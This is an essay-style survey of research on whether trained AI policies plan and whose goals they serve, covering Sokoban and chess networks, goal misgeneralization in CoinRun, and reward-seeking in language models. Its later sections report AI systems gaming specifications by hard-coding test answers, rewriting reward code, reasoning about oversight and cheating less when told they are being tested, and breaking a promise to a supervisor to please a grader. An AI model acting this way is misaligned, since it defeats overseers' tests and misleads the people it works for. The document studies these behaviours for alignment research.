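The parallel may be more than an analogy. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed that the brain does something like meta-reinforcement learning, in which dopamine helps train the prefrontal cortex to work as a fast learning system of its own. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* applies this framework to a task in which the better of two options keeps switching. The model's weights are frozen during testing, so it follows the switches only through changes in its activity. Real brains also change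 their connections, and the theory may be wrong. But if it is even partly right, the reply would imply that people lack control when they adjust quickly to something new, which is when they seem to exercise it most.

A defender could require that the way of learning itself be open to change. But then a further rule determines how it changes, and that rule came from somewhere too. The requirement has no obvious stopping point, and no animal or machine could meet it at every level. Requiring instead that the changes happen in the weights avoids this regress, but it is hard to see why it should matter for control whether a number that tracks the state of the knee is stored as a weight or as an activation.

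The defender can still claim that the two adjustments differ in how long they last. The driver's slow learning never stops, so a month with the weak brakes will permanently change how she drives. The frozen robot's adjustment lasts only as long as its memory, so if somebody restarts it with its knee still locked, it will tip forwards again and need another two or three seconds to find its balance.

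## Whether trained policies plan ahead internally

The four-legged robot with the locked knee could tip forwards and still find a new gait, but in some tasks a mistake can't be undone. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. To do well, a player must either work out the moves beforehand or have very good rules of thumb about which pushes to avoid. Engineers can build a planner into a program, but anyone who thinks control requires search also needs to know whether ordinary training ever produces a planner.

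### What would count as evidence

Strong play alone is weak evidence of planning, because a good set of rules of thumb can also produce it. Guez, Mirza and colleagues proposed three behavioural signs of planning in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). A program that plans should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to compute. The last sign is the most useful here, because extra time can let a search examine more options but does not improve a stored answer.

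Behaviour doesn't reveal what a program does with the extra time, so later researchers looked inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues tested whether a network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They looked for internal representations of future actions, tracked how these developed before the network acted, and then altered them to see whether its behaviour changed to match. The last step is necessary because a network may contain information that it doesn't use.

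Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan from search, a distinction the argument about control needs. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search is a process that generates several full or partial plans, predicts how each would turn out and selects the best. A commuter who knows every turn on the way to work has a plan without comparing routes that morning. Finding future actions represented inside a network is therefore direct evidence of a plan but only indirect evidence of search.

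### The network that plays Sokoban

Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network with no built-in planning procedure. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the version most later work examines, three layers of the network run three times before each action, and each run is called a "tick".

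After training, the DRC network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A rival network built to simulate future moves solved 84%. The DRC network had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues then made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, while nothing on the board changed. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting, so memory alone isn't enough to benefit from the extra time.

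Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design and read its memory with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never." Each probe had 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers for its square. Probes that received the board instead of the network's memory did much worse, so the network had already computed much of what the probes predicted.

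Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues forced the network to wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the routes matched its later moves more closely.

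They then edited the routes. A probe scores each direction by multiplying the square's numbers by a list of weights and adding up the results, so adding those weights to the square's numbers raises the score:

```
score for "left" at a square  =  w_left · g      g = the network's 32 numbers
edit                          :  g  →  g + w_left
```

The test levels had a short way and a long way to the same result, and the network normally took the short one. The researchers marked the short way "never" and added a direction that led onto the long way. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long way:

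| Layer edited | Player takes the long way | Box takes the long way |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Third, random edits | 27.8% | 4.1% |

So the routes influence what the network does. But the researchers had built these simple levels by hand, and the effect is smaller on hard standard levels. There, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a box as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Many of the failures seemed to be edits that would have jammed a box against a wall. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. It may be correcting disturbances to its plan as the balancing robot corrects its lean. But each edit also left contradictory information on other squares, and Taufeeque and colleagues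 think this may have made the network malfunction.

Probes of the network predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Six steps of waiting raised the network's success rate by 4.7%, because in the levels it could solve only after waiting, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early and blocked the rest.

Training also seems to have taught the network to delay moves it can't undo until its plan is further along. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces the reward. During these circles, the match between the plan and the network's later moves improves by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at other times. If the researchers make the network wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappear.

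### Whether the Sokoban network searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the network doesn't search. They found that it held one plan at a time and improved it, but saw no sign that it held several plans and assigned a value to each. The benefit of waiting also didn't correlate with how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, reached the opposite conclusion and worked out much of the procedure from the weights. The network stores its plan in "path channels", each a grid of numbers the size of the board. A high number on a square in one of the "right" channels means that a box on that square will go right. Small blocks of weights start a path beside each box and each target, extend it square by square, and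 stop it at obstacles. If a path turns out not to work, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last part, which lets another path grow. When two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks they trained separately.

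Suppose, as a simplified case, that a path grows by one square per tick from each end. A route of 6 squares joins up after 3 ticks, in time for the first action. A route of 12 squares needs 6 ticks, so it is ready only for the second action. If both routes work, the network takes the shorter one because it connects first, even though the network hasn't counted the squares. If only the longer one works, the network may act before finding it, unless something makes it wait.

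Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that searches for what scores well on an objective it represents internally. The 2025 evidence is better than the 2024 evidence because it shows alternative plans forming, failing and competing. "Search" describes that accurately, but the claim about an objective is less well supported. The network compares pieces of routes by the strength of a signal that doesn't reflect a route's length, even though each step reduces the reward. Built-in biases towards some directions can also break ties. So the network selects among partial plans by whether they seem to work, but it doesn't score complete plans as a textbook planner would.

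It is also a favourable case, because a memory laid out like the board suits a game played on a grid. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

### Playing chess from stored evaluations

Chess shows how well a policy can perform without explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in each. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and it spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion moves. The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. The transformer plays by estimating the chance of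 winning after each legal move and choosing the move with the highest estimate.

Ruoss and colleagues compared it with other programs on 10,000 puzzles and in a tournament. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero combine a neural network with a tree search, and the researchers tested both with the search switched on and off:

| Player | Searches while playing | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
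| 270M transformer | no | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

Against people in fast online games, the transformer earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized the answers. It stores a general way of estimating the result of a search, and is the clearest example of amortized planning in the literature. Searching during play still adds a lot of strength. Leela with search is rated 566 points higher than its policy network alone, so it can expect to score about 96% of the available points in a match between the two.

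The transformer also has a weakness one would expect of a player without a plan. If one move starts a forced mate in three and another starts a forced mate in five, both look certain to win. The transformer has no record of its previous choice, so it can start on one mate, switch to the other, and fail to win. The researchers dealt with this by having Stockfish choose the move when all of the top five looked virtually certain to win.

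"No explicit search" describes only how the researchers used the network. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer could still carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. In their tests, deeper networks played better, up to about 16 layers.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for that kind of computation in Leela's policy network, with the tree search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a first move, the opponent replies, and the player then makes the third move, which the first was meant to prepare. Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers could examine the numbers for the square where the third move would land.

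The researchers first ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied the numbers for the third move's square into its run on the real position. In the tenth layer, this lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Copying an unrelated square had a much smaller effect. They also found a component that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Finally, a probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

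This is good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this and also looked for look-ahead over more moves. Cruz found traces of it up to the seventh move, though they are faint by then. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two about equally good continuations. Disrupting the third move of one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as it should if the network is considering both. Probes could partly read the opponent's replies, but those replies had no significant direct effect, whereas an ordinary chess search depends on them. Cruz can't rule out that the network is doing sophisticated pattern matching rather than true planning.

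Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the computations behind particular moves in a newer Leela network and found largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves. In one position, the network gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8%) than a queen move that delivers checkmate (28.8%). They attributed the mistake to too much weight on a defensive consideration. The parallel pathways could be how the network compares options, but they could also be separate rules of thumb that each raise the probability of a move.

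Leela had a planner to imitate during training and the Sokoban network did not, so Leela is weaker evidence that a network can learn to plan on its own. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the released network's policy is trained to match how often a tree search visited each move. Jenner and colleagues say that the version they studied also learned from an earlier model's searches. Leela may therefore have learned to look ahead by imitating those searches.

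### Solving a puzzle and playing something else

A network can also look ahead correctly and then not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the network's final output was a different move. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual.

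The late layers shift towards safe play, and the forgotten solutions are mostly sacrifices and other forcing moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activations to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, though it failed some that it had previously solved. The training objective did not cause the forgetting, because the search that Leela's policy learns to imitate would have put 93% of its visits on the right move.

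Leela's network has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose, so comparing the two ratings would have been enough to solve the puzzle. Leela's full engine does solve forgotten puzzles when it searches long enough. The policy network has computed the solution along one line of play, but in these positions it chooses its move based on a stored preference for safety, not by comparing how it would rate each option.

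### Planning in language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, but it may prepare for later tokens while producing the current one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives a two-part test for such planning. An internal feature must encode a particular future token, and changing that feature must affect the text leading up to that token. Suppose a model is about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "night". If a feature already encodes "light", and suppressing it changes both the ending and the words before it, the model was planning its rhyme. If the words before the ending stay the same, the model may have found the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

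*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly separates the two kinds of evidence. The weaker kind is information about future text that a probe can read, and the stronger is a location where swapping the internal numbers changes what the model goes on to write. According to *ParaScopes* (2025), some of the best evidence comes from studies that trace a model's internal circuits, including one on planning in poems. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that such explanations hold only for the prompts the researchers examined, whereas their own account of the Sokoban network comes from its weights and applies to every level.

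A model can plan a rhyme without searching, by settling on the first suitable word. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent alternatives in artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. The models kept some information about correct continuations that they didn't use. How far ahead they prepared depended on the task, and their predictions relied most on recent computation. Keeping alternatives available is part of search, but a model could do that without evaluating them.

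### Reasoning step by step at run time

Many current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which moves some of the planning out of the network and into text. Suppose someone asks for a number that leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, a remainder of 3 on division by 5, and a remainder of 2 on division by 7. A model might write:

```
the first two conditions allow 8, 23, 38, ...
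8 divided by 7 leaves 1        no
23 divided by 7 leaves 2       yes, so the answer is 23
```

Each line of the chain of thought may draw on stored arithmetic, but the policy finds the answer by proposing candidates, testing them against the conditions and rejecting one that fails. This is direct optimization at run time, with frozen weights. It also passes the behavioural test about thinking time, since the policy can try more candidates in a longer chain.

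Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning language model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then trains the model to produce the chains that succeed. Leela's development has the same structure. A search finds good moves, and the network learns to propose them as first guesses in later searches. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban network's revised plans to the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning.

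A frozen model that works like this therefore does more than execute stored answers. It can still be described as executing a stored method of searching for answers, but so can Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead through possible moves.

Some chains of reasoning are not searches, though. A model that writes out a long multiplication follows one procedure from start to finish without comparing alternatives. Even text that looks like a search may not be what produces the answer, because the model could have reached 23 before writing anything. The causal test applies here too. If a researcher changes "leaves 1" to "leaves 2" in the second line, a model that relies on its written reasoning should answer 8.

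### What this means for the search requirement

Model-free training produced a network that forms routes, discards some and chooses between others, and a reasoning model can do something similar in writing. People who think control requires search therefore can't assume that a policy doesn't search just because nobody gave it a planner.

The requirement also needs more than the presence of a search in the network. In a "forgotten" puzzle, some layers of Leela's network find the winning move, but the network plays a different one. A supporter of the requirement should therefore say that a search counts only if it determines the action. This amendment is sensible, but it means that the same network can control its move in one position and merely react in the next, depending on which of its layers determine the move, and someone watching the game couldn't tell which had happened.

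The transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations is the hardest case for the view that control requires looking ahead. If the transformer doesn't look ahead internally, it only compares stored estimates for the legal moves, much as a Q-learning policy does. The view then implies that it has no control over its game, even though it beats most people and answers every threat with a suitable move. It also implies that a weak program that searches two moves ahead has control, even though that program would lose to the transformer.

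The waiting experiments show more clearly what search adds. A policy that can search, or at least improve its plan, can use more computation in a harder situation, and the Sokoban network delays its irreversible moves to do so. A delay would not help the stored rule that multiplies an error by −0.7. The two differ in what they can control and how well, but the stored rule still reduces the error.

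The two-wheeled robot might meet the search requirement for some of its behavior and not the rest. Researchers could train probes on its network's memory to find out whether the network represents a route around an obstacle before the robot starts to turn. Catching a fall leaves much less time for planning. If the network turned out to plan routes but correct balance by reflex, then under the search requirement it would control where the robot goes but not whether the robot stays upright, even though it adjusts the robot's balance at every step.

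## Whose objective the policy's behaviour serves

The Sokoban network plans routes that end with boxes on targets, which is also what earned reward during its training. One could therefore see the network as the optimizer's instrument, with no direction of its own. But if a policy steers competently towards something its training was never meant to encourage, the training objective doesn't describe where the policy is heading, and the steering looks more like the policy's own.

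Experiments can show whether policies do this. Whether it would tell us anything about control is a further question.

### What reward does to the weights

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of a trained policy. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical signal, so many people had expected a capable enough policy to try to maximize that signal. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. He didn't expect training to produce such systems by default, though he limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient training.

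The mathematics of that kind of training supports part of his claim. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, gives the standard formula. In slightly simplified notation:

```
objective:  J(θ)  = average of r(x, y)
gradient:   ∇J(θ) = average of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x; θ)
```

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt, y for the policy's response, r for the reward and π for the probability that the policy gives that response. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π makes the response more likely. The reward only determines how far to move them in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the reward is negative.

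Take a policy that chooses between two actions and has one parameter for each, a and b. Both start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The policy takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, and the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is also 1:

```
P(first) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

direction that makes "first" more likely:
    a: 1 − 0.5 =  0.5
    b:   − 0.5 = −0.5

new a = 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5    =  0.5
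new b = 0 + 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5

new P(first) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 0.73
```

A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5.

This policy has no inputs, so it never received the reward, which was used to calculate the changes to a and b. The reward made the policy more likely to choose the first action but gave it no information about rewards. If we freeze the policy now and reward only the second action, it will still choose the first 73% of the time. The update also works the same way whether or not the reward represents anyone's goal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies the same procedure to rewards that don't indicate whether a response is correct.

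Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led up to it, such as those for recognizing and grasping trash. The robot might later learn that the button delivers reward. But if its decisions have so far depended on trash and not on reward, learning this gives it no motive to seize the button.

His other argument is that selection by reward can't establish whether the trainer will get a robot that seeks reward or one that seeks to bin trash. If a robot earns reward exactly when trash goes into the bin, both kinds behave the same way, so training doesn't favour one over the other.

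In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on human and animal motivation, de Font-Reaulx (2026) separates the same two roles. Light on the retina updates our estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is not about the light. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals similarly update our estimates of what is valuable without being the thing we value. On this account, stimulating the signal directly would be like creating an optical illusion. The comparison suits creatures that form estimates of value. The two-parameter policy forms no such estimates and pursues nothing, so the first half of Turner's claim, that reward changes the policy, is enough to describe it.

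### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence that policies can pursue something other than the intended objective comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play the game with the coin always at the right-hand end. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When they then moved the coin to random places, the network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

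This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. A policy that ran into the first enemy would have failed differently, by losing its abilities.

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the coin mattered. When the coin was moved, a network trained in the same way got it in 59.13% of levels, largely by running into it on the way. A baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained network could have done better simply because it was better at staying alive and not getting stuck.

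Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games. A network that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to go to a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the network earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the network often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing.

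Language models have shown something similar. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent in a grid world where a key opens a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still changed the agent's route. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games.

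The CoinRun failure is not hard to prevent once it is known. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the network seek coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may or may not be enough. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner misses at most 1% of the available reward. If training stops when the policy is within 1% of the best possible score, it can produce this mouse. In their experiments, ordinary training taught the substitute goal until about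 10% of levels distinguished the two goals in two games, and about 1% in a third.

They also tried training methods in which an adversary looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's own. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those mazes. The most flexible adversary, when given the exact best score for every level, avoided the problem in all three games even when separating levels were very rare. With a poorer estimate of the best score, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

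These substitute goals are at least partly systematic. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 networks to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Some networks had one target object, and others had a second target in a later stage. Brown and Young then put each network into mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had never required the networks to choose, yet a single score for each object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. So the networks had something like a consistent ranking of the objects.

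Their training also largely explained the ranking. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second target didn't share. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts a network's preferences from the sequence of objects it trained on. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the gem and the line, so we can't assume that networks always prefer one kind of feature.

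A policy may also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) examined a network that pursued several goals depending on the context. Eleven of its internal channels tracked the position of the cheese in the maze. The researchers could change where the network went by changing a single activation, without changing the weights.

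### When a policy can pursue reward

Turner's critics mostly accept that reward isn't automatically a policy's goal, but they object that his argument covers too few systems. A planning program that picks the future with the highest predicted reward optimizes for predicted reward by construction, and so does a program that keeps the highest-scoring of many answers from a language model.

One critic argued that the claim fails even for policies from model-free training. A frozen network without inputs that has learned to pull the left of two levers will keep pulling it even when only the right one gives a reward. But a frozen network trained by meta-reinforcement learning, which receives its past rewards as inputs, soon switches to the right lever.

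The training method alone therefore doesn't determine whether a policy responds to reward. The critic added that a model-based method can also produce a policy that doesn't pursue reward, for instance if engineers compress a planner's choices into a fixed rule that takes little compute.

But a policy can respond to reward without wanting it. The network that switches levers uses reward as evidence about which lever works, and the task offers no goal besides reward. To find out whether a policy pursues the reward or the task, a researcher needs a situation where it can achieve one without the other. People face such situations. Human brains learn from reward and can plan, yet many people say they would refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasant experiences, and some sacrifice themselves for their families.

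Turner's argument is also harder to apply to language models, because it assumed that a policy early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. That is true of the robot with the trash, but before its reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read about reward functions, graders and AI systems that cheat. If it sometimes reasons "this will score well" and then does score well, the update can make such reasoning more likely. Turner later conceded that he had overlooked this. He said he considered reward-optimizing models more likely than he had in 2022, but still didn't expect ordinary training to produce them.

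### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

By 2025, language models had become notorious for reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. A coding model might write the expected test answers into a program instead of making the program work. Many people asked Turner whether this refuted his view.

Turner answered that the term covers two things. Writing in the test answers is "specification gaming", an unintended solution that happens to score well. Reward optimization would mean seeking a higher number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes the reward. He pointed to an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model gradually towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

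The two-action example shows that specification gaming doesn't require a policy to care about reward. If hard-coding an answer earns reward, the update makes hard-coding more likely, just as it made the first action more likely. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar experiments with four games that each contained a loophole, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned classic grid-world safety tests into text and found that models can also game a specification without any training on the task.

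More recent experiments test whether models think about what scores well. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI describes "metagaming", which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. OpenAI examined saved checkpoints of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before the model's safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general increased on tests of both alignment and ability, and in one environment it increased even though the model's reasoning did not get longer.

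Safety training had mixed effects. In a task that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late checkpoint and the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the first task had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* disputes OpenAI's reading of the published transcripts.

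*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses an even simpler setup. The prompt asks for one kind of number, but a field labelled "reward" implies that another kind will score better. The late o3 checkpoint followed this hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model did. It sometimes did so even when told that following the hint would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. It didn't follow the hint when the researchers changed the label to "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just doing whatever the field suggested.

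### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reading a model's reasoning can mislead, since a model may write about reward without acting on it, or act on it without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Stating the belief in a prompt might make the model suspect a test, so they instead trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, written as if the belief were true.

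They made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. The first learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, and the second learned the reverse. A model that follows the grader will switch style between the copies in one direction, and a model that follows users will switch in the other:

```
gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B
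    − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A
```

Setting the two preferences against each other matters because a model that learns only that graders like a style might use that style because it believes users like it too. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though it did less well with the model trained to please users.

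The next experiment used the same approach to study honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the others had learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
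|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In coding tasks, too, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its choices in conflicts between other parties changed much less. Training models to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, both open models.

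This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks will score well. It doesn't meet Turner's definition, though, because a model may seek the grader's approval as a means to something else. Redwood Research, which supplied the two models trained to cheat, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a range of other motivations plausible. The o3 results also come from one training run, in mostly short coding tasks.

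The o3 findings may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test in December on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that such training automatically produces reward-seeking.

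In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These tests are quick and tentative. A December news report by Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. If some of that improvement depends on signs that the model is being checked, a lower rate of cheating in tests won't show which objective its behaviour serves.

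### From a different goal to control

Some policies pursue substitutes for the intended goal, and some may pursue the score itself. The fact that nobody wanted the result of the first kind's behaviour does not by itself show that those policies have control.

The CoinRun network doesn't support that inference, although it does seem to have control. When it passes the coin and runs to the end, it gets over obstacles in levels it has never seen, adjusting its jumps to where they are. It did this just as well when the coin was at the end, so there was evidence that it was steering before the coin was moved. Moving the coin revealed what it was steering towards.

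Misdirected behaviour can also occur without control. Suppose somebody records the button presses from one successful run and plays them back in the same level with the coin moved. The character runs to the end and misses the coin, as the network's character did. Nobody would say the recording had acquired its own goal. To exclude such cases, Langosco and colleagues require in their definition that a policy's path through the level be more probable if the policy has some goal than if it is an unoptimized "device".

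All four combinations are possible:

| | Gets the coin, as intended | Runs past the coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Adjusts to the level** | network trained with coins in varied places | network trained with the coin always at the end |
| **Doesn't adjust** | recording played in its original level | recording played after the coin moves |

The two networks in the top row differ only in how varied their training levels were. If a policy needed a divergent goal to have control, the researchers would have taken control away from the network by training it on more varied levels. A taxi driver controls the car whether he takes you to the address you asked for or to the wrong one.

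Someone who assigns control to the training process can add that training produced the wrong goal just as it would have produced the right one. The network didn't choose to prefer the end of the level, and Brown and Young could predict such preferences from the order of training. This is true, but it repeats the argument about origins. It applies equally to the network that gets the coin, so the difference between the two networks' goals doesn't support either side.

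The divergence does undermine a more specific claim, that the optimizer pursues its objective through the policy. If that were so, something should bring the behaviour back towards the coin after the coin moves, but nothing does unless someone restarts training on the new levels.

During the original training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were the same event. The formula would have given reward for a coin in the middle and none for an empty corner at the end, but neither case occurred in training. The researchers clearly wanted the network to get the coin, but the optimizer's objective is less clear. The network diverges from that objective if it means the formula, but pursues it well if it means whatever actually distinguished good runs from bad ones in those levels.

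The late o3 checkpoint is a problem for the opposite inference, that a policy whose goal matches the optimizer's objective is merely an instrument. To the extent that the checkpoint seeks the grader's approval, its goal is about as close to what the optimizer scored as a policy's goal could be. By the reasoning that began with Sokoban, it should look like a tool with no direction of its own. Yet it keeps or breaks a promise depending on what it believes about the grader, and it sides with the grader against the company that trained it. It adjusts its behaviour more flexibly than the CoinRun network does, and OpenAI would not describe it as doing what the company wanted.

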